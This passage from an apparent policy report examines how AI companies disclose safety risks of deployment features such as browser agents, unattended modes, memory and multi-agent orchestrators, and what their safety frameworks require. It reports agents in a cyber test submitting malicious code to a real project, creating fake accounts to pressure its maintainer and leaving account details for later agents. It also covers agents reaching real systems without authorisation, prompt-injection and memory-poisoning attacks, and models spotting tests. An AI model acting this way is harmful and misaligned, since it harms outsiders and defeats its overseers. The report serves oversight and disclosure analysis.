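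An outside test gives the clearest view of how an autonomy mode affects risk when the model and its tools stay fixed. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using the same browser tools. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode, so the less restricted setting more than tripled the success rate. The setting made little difference for Anthropic's latest models, where attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks bypassed and never in auto mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and the test excluded the safeguards built into both companies' browser extensions.

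These results suggest that step-by-step approval gives an ordinary user little protection against a rare dangerous command. Human oversight can still be useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and intervening.

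Feature B also removes that second kind of oversight, because nobody is watching an unattended run. B may be safer than what most users have now if a good classifier replaces the prompts, but it resembles Full Access mode if nothing replaces them.

Autonomy can also grow without a launch. The same Anthropic study measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. It also reports that the figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

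### Memory

Memory changes a model's input before the user types anything. The system stores facts, a profile or pieces of old conversations, and adds some of them to the next prompt.

In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on all of a user's past conversations. Later that month the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that memory made the effects worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. Because the update changed the model itself, the episode does not show how much memory contributed.

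Controlled studies can isolate the effect of memory by giving one model the same question with and without stored context. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Condensed user profiles, which are close to what commercial memory features store, produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a reported 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied by model and by type of context. For one model, Llama 4 Scout, even invented conversations unrelated to the user raised agreement by 15%, so some of the effect may come from having a long history in the prompt, regardless of its content.

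The study also found that models echoed a user's political or personal outlook only when they could infer it accurately from the context. Short tests on a fresh account are therefore misleading, because the system has no history to infer from and the behaviour may appear only after weeks of use.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models on cases designed to expose failures of long-term memory. The median model failed 97% of the cases in which a stored belief could lead it to agree with the user, and 53% of those in which it should have left a stored fact out of an unrelated task. Because the benchmark contains only difficult cases, these rates are little guide to how often such failures happen in normal use, but they do show that current models are poor at deciding when to ignore what they have stored. Users want some personalisation, such as a system that remembers they are vegetarian and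 stops suggesting steak. It becomes a problem when the system also softens its view of a user's business plan, or mentions their medical history in a letter to their landlord.

Persistent memory makes prompt injection worse in a way that a single-session test would miss. Without memory, a hostile instruction usually stops working when the conversation ends. If it gets into memory, it can affect every later session until someone finds and deletes it. For a person who uses the product ten times a week, an attack that goes unnoticed for six months could affect about 260 sessions. The attack can also arrive before the system is able to do damage. A page read in March could influence what the system does in May, after the user has connected a bank account.

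People already attempt this outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had tried to plant instructions favouring themselves in AI assistants' memories, using more than 50 different prompts. Microsoft counted attempts, many of which may have failed. The aim was marketing, but the same method could just as easily promote a fraudulent investment.

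Memory also increases privacy risk because it stores what a user has revealed over months in one place. An attacker who hijacks a chatbot without memory can take the current conversation. With memory, the attacker may also get anything the system retrieves about the user's health, work or family. Features A and C are therefore more dangerous together than separate tests of each would suggest. Hostile content in the browser can make the system retrieve personal data from memory and send it out through the browser.

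### The July 2026 cyber testing incident

In July 2026, agents with open internet access and reduced safeguards attacked real people during tests at UK AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.

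In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

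Internet access was necessary for this particular harm, because the agent could not have reached the maintainer without it. The effect of the missing classifiers is unknown, because AISI did not run the same challenge with them switched on. Other conditions may have contributed. Some task prompts contained errors that led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs as they happened.

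A matched test would run the same model on the same tasks in four configurations, with internet access on and off and classifiers on and off. The internet would have to be simulated, and the runs would have to be isolated from each other. In July, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore not independent, and 9 out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often the behaviour would recur. The messages also served as a makeshift memory, which the agents created using only internet access.

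AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, all with the classifiers off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four. Because only the model varied, these results show that the model matters a great deal, but they cannot show how much the safeguards would have helped. The lower rates for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, since those models more often recognised the scenario as a test of their behaviour.

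When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account, while the reasoning of the other five models mostly treated an attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 scored zero because it never delivered an attack in these scenarios, but that score might rise if a product update gave it a working email account. A company could learn this only by reading why the model stopped, because a model that stops because it considers the attack harmful also scores zero.

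AISI stresses that the public cannot get the models in the configuration it tested. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into the generally available Fable 5. Systems can also get internet access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which an evaluation partner's misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described an offline simulation. Claude then gained unauthorised access to real systems. In all four cases, a list of the tools the testers intended to provide would have omitted internet access.

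### Changed instructions

Changing the text a model reads can change what it does, even when its weights stay the same. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that the model was about to read. They first added up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction therefore stopped most of the attacks, but not reliably enough to depend on.

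The best-known failures of this kind in a public product involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

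In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI traced this to a software update that restored old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. Grok then copied the extremism in some users' posts. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that the update had been active for 16 hours. It identified the responsible lines by removing instructions and observing the effect, which is the right kind of test, though outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of the results.

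By July xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts, as it had promised in May. xAI said the harm came from instructions it had retired and did not know were still running. Neither a duty to document planned launches nor a public copy of the intended prompt would have revealed them.

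## What companies publish when they ship a feature

Outsiders who want to judge the risks of a new feature depend mostly on what the company has chosen to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Staufer, Feng and colleagues in February 2026, is the broadest survey of such documents and covers 30 widely used agents. As mentioned earlier, it found agent-specific system cards for only four, and even those mostly reflect the release of new models.

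### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for candidate products and found 95. To qualify, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change things outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. It also needed some sign of influence, such as 10,000 searches a year or a developer worth at least $1 billion. They left out coding-only assistants and anything the public couldn't use. The final 30 were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 tools for automating business tasks.

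Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 fields total, covering topics from pricing to approval rules and outside testing. Each researcher filled in the same fields for every agent, which helps consistency, and a second person reviewed every entry. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. According to the project's *Further Details* page, 23% responded, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

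The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and nothing on third-party testing for 23. Of 240 safety-related fields, 135 were empty. Developers had published capability benchmark scores for nine agents, often without any safety results.

The four agent-specific cards cover ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and Codex with newly trained models, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is itself a model. Willison recalls that Claude Code first appeared as a bullet point in the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the four is a clear case of a company writing a card because it added a feature to an unchanged model.

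Staufer and colleagues used only public information for the Index and did not test the agents, so an empty field may mean that a company ran tests without publishing the results. They also recorded only information specific to the agent, so a company that reports its agent tests in a model card can appear to disclose less than it does. The Index covers information up to 31 December 2025, so it does not include Claude Code's auto mode or other later launches.

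Some of the counts also disagree. The AI Agent Index home page gives 227 empty fields out of 1,350, while the University of Cambridge announcement gives 198. The paper finds known incidents or security concerns for eight agents, and the announcement for five. The paper names four agent-specific cards in its results but counts only two in a case study. One of the four is for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which is not on the project's own list of 30 agents. The paper reports third-party testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, although OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent describes testing by several outside organisations. These discrepancies make the exact figures less reliable but don't undermine the main finding.

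### Launches and their documents

The Index shows which documents existed on one date, but not when they appeared or whether a feature or a new model prompted them. The table below adds this information for some of the best-known launches since late 2024. "None announced" means the company presented the launch as a product change and announced no new model with it.

| Date | Launch | New weights? | Main safety document | Timing | Risks or safeguards covered |
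|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct 2024 | Anthropic's computer use (beta) | Yes | Model card addendum and blog post | Same day | Misuse, prompt injection, severe risks |
| 23 Jan 2025 | OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent | Yes | System card | Same day | Harmful tasks, mistakes, prompt injection |
| 2 Feb 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | Yes | System card | 23 days later | Prompt injection, data leaks, severe risks |
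| 10 Apr 2025 | ChatGPT memory of all past conversations | None announced | Blog post and help page | Same day | Privacy controls |
| 16 May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex | Yes | System card addendum | Same day | Malware, prompt injection, mistakes |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Yes | System card | Same day | Prompt injection, mistakes, misuse, biological risk |
| Aug 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | None announced | Blog post | Same day | Prompt injection |
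| 7 Oct 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Yes | System card | Same day | Misuse, unexpected actions, prompt injection |
| 21 Oct 2025 | OpenAI's Atlas browser | None announced | Blog post | Same day, with more in December | Prompt injection, mistakes |
| 28 Jan 2026 | Auto browse in Google Chrome | None announced | Blog post | Seven weeks earlier | Prompt injection |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Agent teams in Claude Code | Yes, launched with Opus 4.6 | The new model's card | Same day | Agent misuse, prompt injection |
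| Mar 2026 | Claude Code auto mode | None announced | Blog post | Same month | Dangerous actions, prompt injection |
| Aug 2026 | Auto mode as Claude Code's default | None announced | Blog post | Same month | Dangerous actions |
| 29 Sept 2026 | OpenAI's Dots, always-on agents | None announced | Product announcement | Same day | Approval of sensitive actions |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Anthropic's 1,000-agent experiment | Yes, published with Fable 5.2 | Blog post and the new model's card | Same day | Containment, monitoring |

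Whenever a launch in the table came with new weights, the company published a card or an addendum. When the company announced no new weights, the main document was a blog post, a product announcement or a help page. This suggests that these companies write cards for models and treat most features as product news. The table covers prominent launches by three companies, so the pattern may be less consistent elsewhere.

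Some features get a card only because they ship with a new model. Anthropic released agent teams alongside a stronger model (The Context, *Claude Opus 4.6 makes multi-agent work feel practical, but not automatic*, 2026). The feature lets a lead agent delegate to several others working in parallel, and users turn it on in a settings file (Osmani, *Claude Code Swarms*, 2026). The card published that day was for Opus 4.6. Judging by the table, if Anthropic had added agent teams a month later, on the same weights, it would probably have written a blog post instead.

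OpenAI has launched several more agents since July 2026. ChatGPT Work, covered in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* (2026), began rolling out on 9 July, and Dots followed in September. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user leaves. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which has its own system card.

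In November, OpenAI introduced Business Agents, which companies can run inside ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026). A week later, OpenAI announced agents that operate healthcare software in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

OpenAI lists new safety documents on a page called *Deployment safety*. In late November, the eight newest entries, which went back to October, covered models, model updates and an image classifier. None covered Business Agents or the healthcare agents, so OpenAI had probably not published a separate card for either. The list doesn't go back far enough to show whether ChatGPT Work or Dots got one.

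Google also publishes less about its products than about its models. The Index lists Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise among its 30 agents, and none of the three had an agent-specific card. Google did explain the main defences for auto browse, which lets Chrome carry out tasks on websites, in December 2025, seven weeks before launch. They include limits on which sites the agent may read from or act on, and a second model that checks each planned action. Outsiders therefore had time to look for weaknesses in the design before subscribers could use the feature.

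### The deep research delay

OpenAI's deep research feature searches the web over many steps and writes a report. The company released it on 2 February 2025 to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan and published the system card on 25 February, the day it extended access to cheaper plans. For 23 days, Pro subscribers used an agent that read pages written by strangers and had no published system card.

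The *Deep research system card* describes risks that mattered to those first customers. An attacker could get the agent to recommend the wrong product, give a false answer, or reveal private information, such as a software access key the user had included in a question. OpenAI had trained the model to resist these attacks and restricted what it could do if one succeeded.

One defence of the 23-day delay is that OpenAI published before most users had access. This defence is stronger for risks that grow with the number of users, such as a rare malicious user seeking help with a weapon, than for prompt injection, which can harm early customers as easily as later ones. A rule requiring disclosure by general availability would have allowed the delay, while one requiring it by the time the first outside users get access would not have.

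### ChatGPT agent's system card

The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows how much a document about a product can add to one about a model. Besides the usual tests for hateful or illegal content, it has a section on risks the product creates: prompt injection, mistakes such as buying the wrong item, and requests for harmful tasks. The section also describes the safeguards meant to contain each one.

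OpenAI also reported that the agent asked permission in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in every test of a financial transaction. Customers need this sort of information before connecting a bank account, but OpenAI would have had no reason to include it in a system card for a chatbot.

ChatGPT agent did worse than the older Operator on some tests. It resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and send out sensitive data, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI ran these tests without the product's monitors, filters and confirmation prompts, so the figures describe the model alone. Although the card is about a product, it doesn't report how often attacks succeed against that product as shipped.

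The card also shows that a feature can make an earlier document out of date. In its original card for o3, OpenAI reported that the model gave false answers to 33% of the questions on PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures. In the ChatGPT agent card, it reported a rate of 2.4% for o3 with browsing switched on, and explained that the earlier figures came from tests without browsing. Browsing made the model more accurate, so a reader who relied on the original card would have been too pessimistic about its accuracy.

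OpenAI listed several launch settings as safeguards. It disabled memory so that attackers could not extract stored information through the agent, and it restricted the agent's network access from the terminal. It also set the agent to pause in sensitive places, such as an email or bank account, if the user stopped watching. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of these settings.

A later deployment feature could therefore change any of these settings. Switching memory on would add feature C to an agent that already browses, and removing the pause would move it towards feature B. In effect, OpenAI had already identified changes that could undermine its assessment. A company could easily commit to updating the card whenever a setting on such a list changes.

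In its most serious finding, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" for biological and chemical risk, which brought extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This was the company's first use of the classification, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. The new model may have influenced this decision as much as the new tools did.

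Outside testing gave OpenAI reasons to change the product. VentureBeat, drawing on the card, reports that testers submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI withheld details of specific prompt-injection attacks to avoid helping future attackers, which is a workable way to disclose a risk.

But a product's card can also go out of date when the model changes. The Index's entry for ChatGPT Agent listed GPT-5.1 and other newer models as available, while the documentation was still the July 2025 system card, which described a model in the o3 family. A company that documents products needs to revisit those documents after model updates as well as feature launches.

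### A new model without a card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. A month later, OpenAI published a web page with safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* noted that system cards described a model's safety only at launch, while OpenAI would keep updating the new page.

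Even a company that publishes many safety documents can therefore release new weights without one. A rule based on new weights also has to define which new models count. Otherwise a company can exempt a model by deciding that it is not advanced enough.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card partly by saying that it introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and was not more intelligent than o3. By the first reason, giving an old model a browser or an unattended mode should make a card more necessary. Six months later, OpenAI launched Atlas, which did introduce a new way to interact, and the Index found no card for it by the end of the year.

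### What each kind of document tells an outsider

A full card is the most useful form when it covers the configuration that people use, because it sets out risks, tests and safeguards together. However, writing one for every feature would be a lot of work, and much of the text would repeat the model's card. An addendum avoids this by describing only what has changed, but readers must also consult the original.

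Companies already use addenda routinely. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed several for model updates in autumn 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic presented its latest alignment risk assessment as a set of changes since the previous one. The same form would suit a new browser or memory setting. A few pages could describe the new permissions, the tests the company repeated and any results that changed.

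Companies also revise cards after publishing them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added prompt-injection results to the GPT-5.6 card in August. Few direct attacks in chat succeeded, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

Revisions to a published card can be hard to follow. Anthropic rated alignment risk as "very low" in one version of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and as "low" in another. A reader who had saved only one version couldn't notice the difference. Dated versions and a changelog would solve most of this problem, and the Fable 5 card does include a changelog.

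That card also led to a change in the product. Anthropic had disclosed a safeguard that would worsen Claude's replies to users on some questions about AI development without telling them, affecting an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that would secretly corrupt its answers, and reported that Anthropic backed down after an outcry from researchers. Users would have struggled to detect the safeguard, but they could object to it because the company had described how the deployed system would behave as well as what the model could do.

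Anthropic's model cards cover a fair amount of system behaviour. For the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested coding and computer-use agents and compared the model with and without the claude.ai system prompt. The prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two products that share weights but differ in their safeguards. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that making Fable 5 generally available opened new pathways to harm.

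Anthropic already accepts in practice that safeguards and access affect risk even when the weights don't change, but it usually reports their effects at the next model release. If a feature ships between releases, readers may wait months for a system card that covers it, and by then the results will be for a different model.

Blog posts can be more informative than cards. Anthropic's posts on Claude for Chrome and auto mode gave the attack and error rates discussed in the previous section, often for several configurations. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) discusses containment in claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork together, which a card for one model would not naturally do. But companies don't have to write a post, include particular tests or publish disappointing results, so readers can't assume that a feature without a post is as safe as a feature with one.

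Help pages are good for learning what a setting does today. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers on approvals, tasks that stop early and agents that delegate to other agents. OpenAI's Codex documentation is more explicit about danger. Codex launched without internet access, and when OpenAI let users turn that access on in June 2025, the company warned them about prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware. These warnings help careful developers choose safer settings, but they don't include how often attacks succeed. Companies also tend to overwrite help pages, so outsiders may be unable to reconstruct what users knew at the time of an incident.

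Since 2019, Microsoft has published transparency notes, a more standardised kind of product document. They describe what an AI service does, its intended uses, where it performs poorly and what choices customers can make. They cover products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, including some built on another company's model. A note usually gives less detail on test results than a frontier model's system card. But because it covers a product, Microsoft can update it when a feature changes, without waiting for a new model.

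Perplexity's Comet browser shows how little a company may publish about a powerful agent. Staufer and colleagues gave it the highest autonomy rating in the Index, but found no safety evaluations or third-party tests of it. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. Outsiders learned about several of Comet's weaknesses from the security researchers who found them.

### Which of the four features companies document

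Feature A, the logged-in browser, has the best disclosure record. Operator, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use all had cards, and Anthropic published figures for its Chrome extension. It probably helps that companies have a well-known threat to test and can report the result as a success rate. But many browser agents still come with little safety information. The Index found that 60% of safety-related fields were empty for browser agents, compared with 44% for chat products.

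Documents about feature B, the unattended mode, mostly describe the controls a company has kept. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent explained when the agent would stop and ask the user. Anthropic went further with auto mode, publishing blog posts that reported the classifier's misses and compared it with human approval. Anthropic had a good result to report, though, and a company that removed approvals without a replacement would have less reason to publish the comparison.

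Feature C, memory, is the least well documented of the four. When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, it explained on its help page how to switch the feature off and delete what the system had saved. Three months later, in the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI cited the risk that remembered information could be stolen as a reason to disable memory in that product. Users of ordinary ChatGPT had to read that card to learn about the risk.

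For feature D, the orchestrator, companies publish research but little about specific products. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of agents. It was not tied to a product launch, so customers can learn from it about the risks of the general approach, but not about how a particular orchestrator behaves.

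According to the website 4o4 AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card describes GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs extra computation in parallel, mostly using test results from the ordinary model. OpenAI tests Pro separately when that setting "could materially impact the relevant risks". This is a sensible rule for an orchestrator too, although the company has to judge what is material before it has run the test.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) is the closest thing to a public report on feature D. In September, Anthropic had published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. In the new experiment, 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. That is up to 28,700 hours of machine work, about 24 times feature D's budget.

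One agent led the work and 999 helped. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, a short outline, some results from the earlier proof and a shared database for dividing up tasks. Each agent worked without internet access in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

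Outsiders can learn a lot from this about how to contain a large team of agents. Martin and colleagues describe the permissions, the instructions and the 19 automatic reminders that encouraged the lead agent to continue, and explain that earlier attempts failed when agents lost track of the project. But proving a theorem in a sealed environment is far safer than most work customers would give an orchestrator, and a proof checker can catch every invalid step. The experiment gives little indication of how 50 agents would behave with internet access, a company's passwords and a task that is harder to check.

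Anthropic published the post on the day it launched Fable 5.2, so a new card came out with it. Disclosure is a harder question when a company releases an orchestrator between models. Whether the company then has to do anything depends first on how its own safety framework defines a change.

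## What company safety frameworks count as a reportable change

OpenAI's main safety framework lists new features among the changes that can call for a new risk assessment. Google ties reassessment to new versions of a model, and Anthropic now relies largely on periodic published reports. None of the three has clearly committed to publish anything when it adds a browser, an unattended mode or memory to an already released model.

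### The harms that the frameworks cover

Frontier safety frameworks deal with severe harm, so they leave out most of what can go wrong with a new feature. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks AI capabilities in three areas that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers similar areas and adds large-scale manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophes such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

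Suppose a flaw in feature A, the logged-in browser, lets criminals steal $500 from each of 100,000 users. The $50 million loss would be thousands of times too small to count as severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The theft would still reach only a twentieth of the dollar threshold.

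Feature C, memory, fits even less well. OpenAI tracks a risk under the Preparedness Framework only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it deals with persuasion under other policies. The framework would probably not cover a memory feature that slowly made a chatbot more sycophantic, even if the change affected hundreds of millions of people.

The companies have other policies for everyday risks, but the frameworks contain their main public commitments to reassess a system after it changes. Deployment features matter for severe risks. For example, a model that can break into well-defended networks is more dangerous if it can work unattended for a day.

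### What OpenAI has committed to assess

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to be the latest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest danger level. OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when its *Safety overview* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

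Each tracked area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High would significantly increase an existing risk, for instance by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon, while a model at Critical would create a new kind of threat. When the framework covers a deployment, OpenAI staff write a Capabilities Report on the test results. If the system has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could happen and how well the protections work.

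Section 3.2 of the framework determines which deployments need this treatment. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use
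- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features", that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable"
- smaller updates, and small models trained to imitate larger ones, if their capabilities rise by an unexpectedly large amount

A new feature therefore requires an assessment only if it is significant and undermines a report that OpenAI has already written. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

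Whether feature B, the unattended mode, would qualify depends on what the earlier Safeguards Report said. The framework lists several arguments OpenAI might use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI could argue that people and monitoring systems oversee the model's actions well enough to stop it, that the model lacks the access to do the damage or cannot persist long enough to do it, or that training has made the model reliably follow instructions and human values.

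If the January report relied on human oversight, removing the approval prompts in May would take away part of its evidence. If it relied on restricted access, adding the browser in March could do the same. If it argued that the model cannot persist, adding memory could weaken that argument. But if the report relied only on how well training had aligned the model, OpenAI could make all three changes and reasonably conclude that the report still applied. The same change may therefore require a new assessment at one company but not at another, even if their models are equally dangerous.

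Feature D, the orchestrator, fits the framework more easily because it raises capability, and it could count as an agentic system that advances the frontier. The clause on internal agents is also useful, since a company is likely to run large teams of agents on its own work before it sells them. However, OpenAI says it tests models with their most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time, so its January tests may already have covered something like D.

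Some of the thresholds also account for tools before a company releases them. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biology if, once connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, whether or not OpenAI sells a product with that connection. A company that applies this definition carefully should discover the danger before it launches the feature. The launch then matters mainly because it may weaken the safeguards.

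### Why test results are a lower bound

OpenAI acknowledges that even careful tests can miss what a model will later do. Its Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework both treat the capabilities found in any one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. Google says outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google put into testing them.

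These statements give the companies a reason to test again when scaffolds improve, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of hacking skill in January, and the company would add safeguards at 50%. If a scaffold released in June raises the score by 12 points, to 52%, the decision not to add safeguards is now wrong, even though the January result was accurate.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests "as needed", which leaves the timing open. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its danger levels to get some warning before a model reaches one. This is close to the safety buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed. A buffer works if later capability gains are smaller than it is, but a company has to choose its size without knowing how large those gains will be.

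### What OpenAI has committed to publish

OpenAI promises to publish less than it promises to assess. Section 5.2 of the Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI will release information about its results for "major deployments". The framework doesn't define the term or say that every deployment needing an assessment under section 3.2 is major.

For a major deployment, OpenAI will publish the scope of its testing, the capability results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

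A significant new feature could therefore go through the whole internal process without producing a public document. In the May mode example, staff might conclude that the old Safeguards Report no longer applied, test the new system and write new reports. The Safety Advisory Group would review them, OpenAI's leadership would approve the launch, and the company would keep a record of the decision. Any employee could ask for a summary of the results, but customers would have no right to one.

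When OpenAI publishes nothing about a launch, outsiders also can't tell why. As the previous section described, the company launched its Atlas browser and its Business Agents without any sign of a separate system card. It may have decided that the framework did not cover these products, or assessed them and decided that they were not major deployments, or not considered the question at all.

OpenAI has reasonable grounds to publish less than it assesses. A team may run dozens of small checks that find nothing, and publishing a report on each would make the important ones hard to find. Reports on internal agents may also reveal unreleased models or security arrangements. But these reasons are weak for a feature that millions of people use and that OpenAI considered significant enough to reassess.

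### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but the newer document covers a wider range of harms, including manipulation and loss of control, and deals more directly with what happens after launch.

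Section 4 is about the reports OpenAI writes on each covered model. For a model subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The section gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk.

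The example about integrations is the clearest reference to deployment features in either of OpenAI's frameworks. Connecting an unchanged model to a browser, a company's files or an orchestrator could qualify. Unlike Google's rule, OpenAI's doesn't require the model to become more capable. The increase in risk still has to be large enough to undermine the case for accepting severe risks, so the $50 million theft probably wouldn't count.

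OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't treat an update as necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. A new browser or unattended mode may leave capabilities unchanged, so the six-month review might not lead to an updated report. The feature would then be reportable only if it met the separate test about integrations. OpenAI also releases new models so frequently that it will often be able to use the exception for an upcoming model.

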